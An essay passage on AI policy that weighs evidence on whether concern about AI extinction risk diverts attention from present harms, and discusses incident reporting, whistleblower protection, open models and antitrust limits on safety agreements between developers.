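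### Whether fear of catastrophe crowds out present harms

Critics often say that talk of extinction takes attention and money away from present harms. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish the evaluation of particular risks from the politics of risk. The critics' complaint is about the politics, because talk of extinction could divert attention and money whether the risk is high or low.

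Richards and colleagues plausibly argue that people take cues from each other about what deserves attention, so public discussion tends to settle on a few subjects, and regulators who design rules for a superintelligence may spend too little time on other problems. Bristow and colleagues suggest that people disagree about whether resources are limited in this way partly because they disagree about how likely uncontrollable AI is.

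In late 2023, after a spring and summer of intense publicity about extinction, an analysis posted on an online forum collected five kinds of evidence. Its author worked in AI governance and was closer to the people worried about extinction than to their critics.

- *Policy.* President Biden's executive order covered many present harms, and members of Congress introduced bills on subjects such as workers' rights and deepfakes. At the British government's AI Safety Summit, however, three of the four discussions of risk concerned catastrophic dangers. The organizers said that existing national and international processes were better suited to problems such as bias.
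- *Web searches.* Interest in well-known critics and organizations working on present harms stayed level or rose. In a statistical model, more searches about extinction went with fewer about copyright and more about the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI. Most other effects were indistinguishable from zero.
- *Followers on Twitter.* Prominent researchers on present harms gained followers faster during and after the publicity than before.
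- *Funding.* The Ford and MacArthur foundations kept making large grants to groups that work on present harms. In November 2023, ten foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying when they would spend it.
- *Climate change.* Few environmentalists complain that fear of a climate catastrophe distracts from overfishing or the loss of habitats. The author considered this a weak parallel, because few environmentalists care only about present damage, whereas many people who work on AI do.

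The main weakness of this evidence is that ChatGPT had made people more interested in AI of every kind. Groups working on present harms grew, but they might have grown faster without the publicity about extinction. The statistical model adjusted for general interest in AI, but the author admitted that it probably left out other causes. A few months is also a short time for foundations to change their priorities.

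Swoboda and colleagues rely partly on this analysis. They add that in 2024 Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the claim of distraction is largely unsupported, though they accept that some trade-offs exist. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development.

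Experiments can separate the effect of publicity from that of general interest in AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered survey experiments from February to June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five news headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI was capable of causing. In the second, they rated how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter. In the third, they gave all three ratings.

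Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines didn't lower ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and those ratings rose slightly in the first experiment. Participants in the third experiment considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

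In the second experiment, however, headlines about extinction lowered the perceived impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for testing many hypotheses, the drop was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). This gives some reason to suspect a small effect, but the third experiment, which was the largest and so the better test, found a rise of 0.11 points that could easily be due to chance.

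*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites these experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because reading five headlines is very different from following months of news coverage, and people can rate two risks as serious without making the choice between them that a legislative committee has to make. Hoes and Gilardi provide good evidence that fear of extinction doesn't make the public indifferent to bias or job loss, but they did not measure how governments or foundations spend their time and money.

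All of this evidence also predates the incidents and training pauses of 2026, which gave governments more reason to discuss loss of control over AI. Crowding out could be worse now than in 2023, or milder if the incidents made legislators more willing to regulate AI of every kind.

### Measures that help with both problems

Some measures don't require choosing between present harms and catastrophic misalignment, including the incident reporting and whistleblower protection that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for resilience. They also call better transparency "unconditionally helpful". If a developer has to publish its test results, outsiders can check them for signs of both racial bias and deception. Outside researchers also need protection from lawsuits, whichever problem they study.

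Mandatory incident reports would give researchers better data than they have now. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, gets its cases from news reports, so it mainly contains failures that journalists found interesting. An agency that received reports from every company could see whether a failure was rare or common, and could spot a dangerous pattern before it caused a disaster.

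Whistleblowers can reveal what a company leaves out of its reports. Swoboda and colleagues mention a complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission, alleging that the company's employee agreements kept staff from warning regulators about safety risks. Such an agreement could equally keep employees from disclosing a discriminatory product or a failed test for deception.

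A law helps with both problems only if legislators write it that way. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents and protects certain employees who warn of catastrophic dangers. It doesn't protect a recruiter who discovers that a hiring tool rejects older applicants. A broader law would protect the recruiter too, but it would cover many more companies and probably meet more opposition.

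### Competition and coordination

Other measures reduce one risk and may increase the other. Open models let small companies compete with the largest developers and let outside researchers study how they work. But once a developer releases a model openly, no one can recall it, even if it proves dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise between the two aims would work. A superintelligence might be easier to contain if a few closely watched companies controlled the technology, but concentrated power makes it easier to commit the abuses that worry Narayanan and Kapoor more. A flaw in a model that everyone relies on could also affect every product built on it.

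Antitrust law creates a similar conflict when AI companies try to agree on safety. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. If the leading developers agreed to delay their next models by six months, customers would wait longer for better products, and a court could treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade.

Good intentions might not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had barred its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies would be in a stronger legal position if they shared information about security flaws or agreed on how to test for deception, because each could still decide what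 to build and when to release it.

Congress could remove much of the conflict by setting a waiting period itself or by exempting narrow safety agreements from antitrust law. The waiting period would bind every developer without requiring them to make a deal. The exemption would need close supervision, since companies could also use a safety agreement to keep out new competitors or protect their profits.

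Legislators choosing between open models and tighter control have to judge how likely a dangerous system is and how much harm concentrated power would do in the meantime, because the tractability of either problem doesn't settle the choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to be ready to change course is easier to follow with some policies than others, because a government can end an antitrust exemption but can't retrieve a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.
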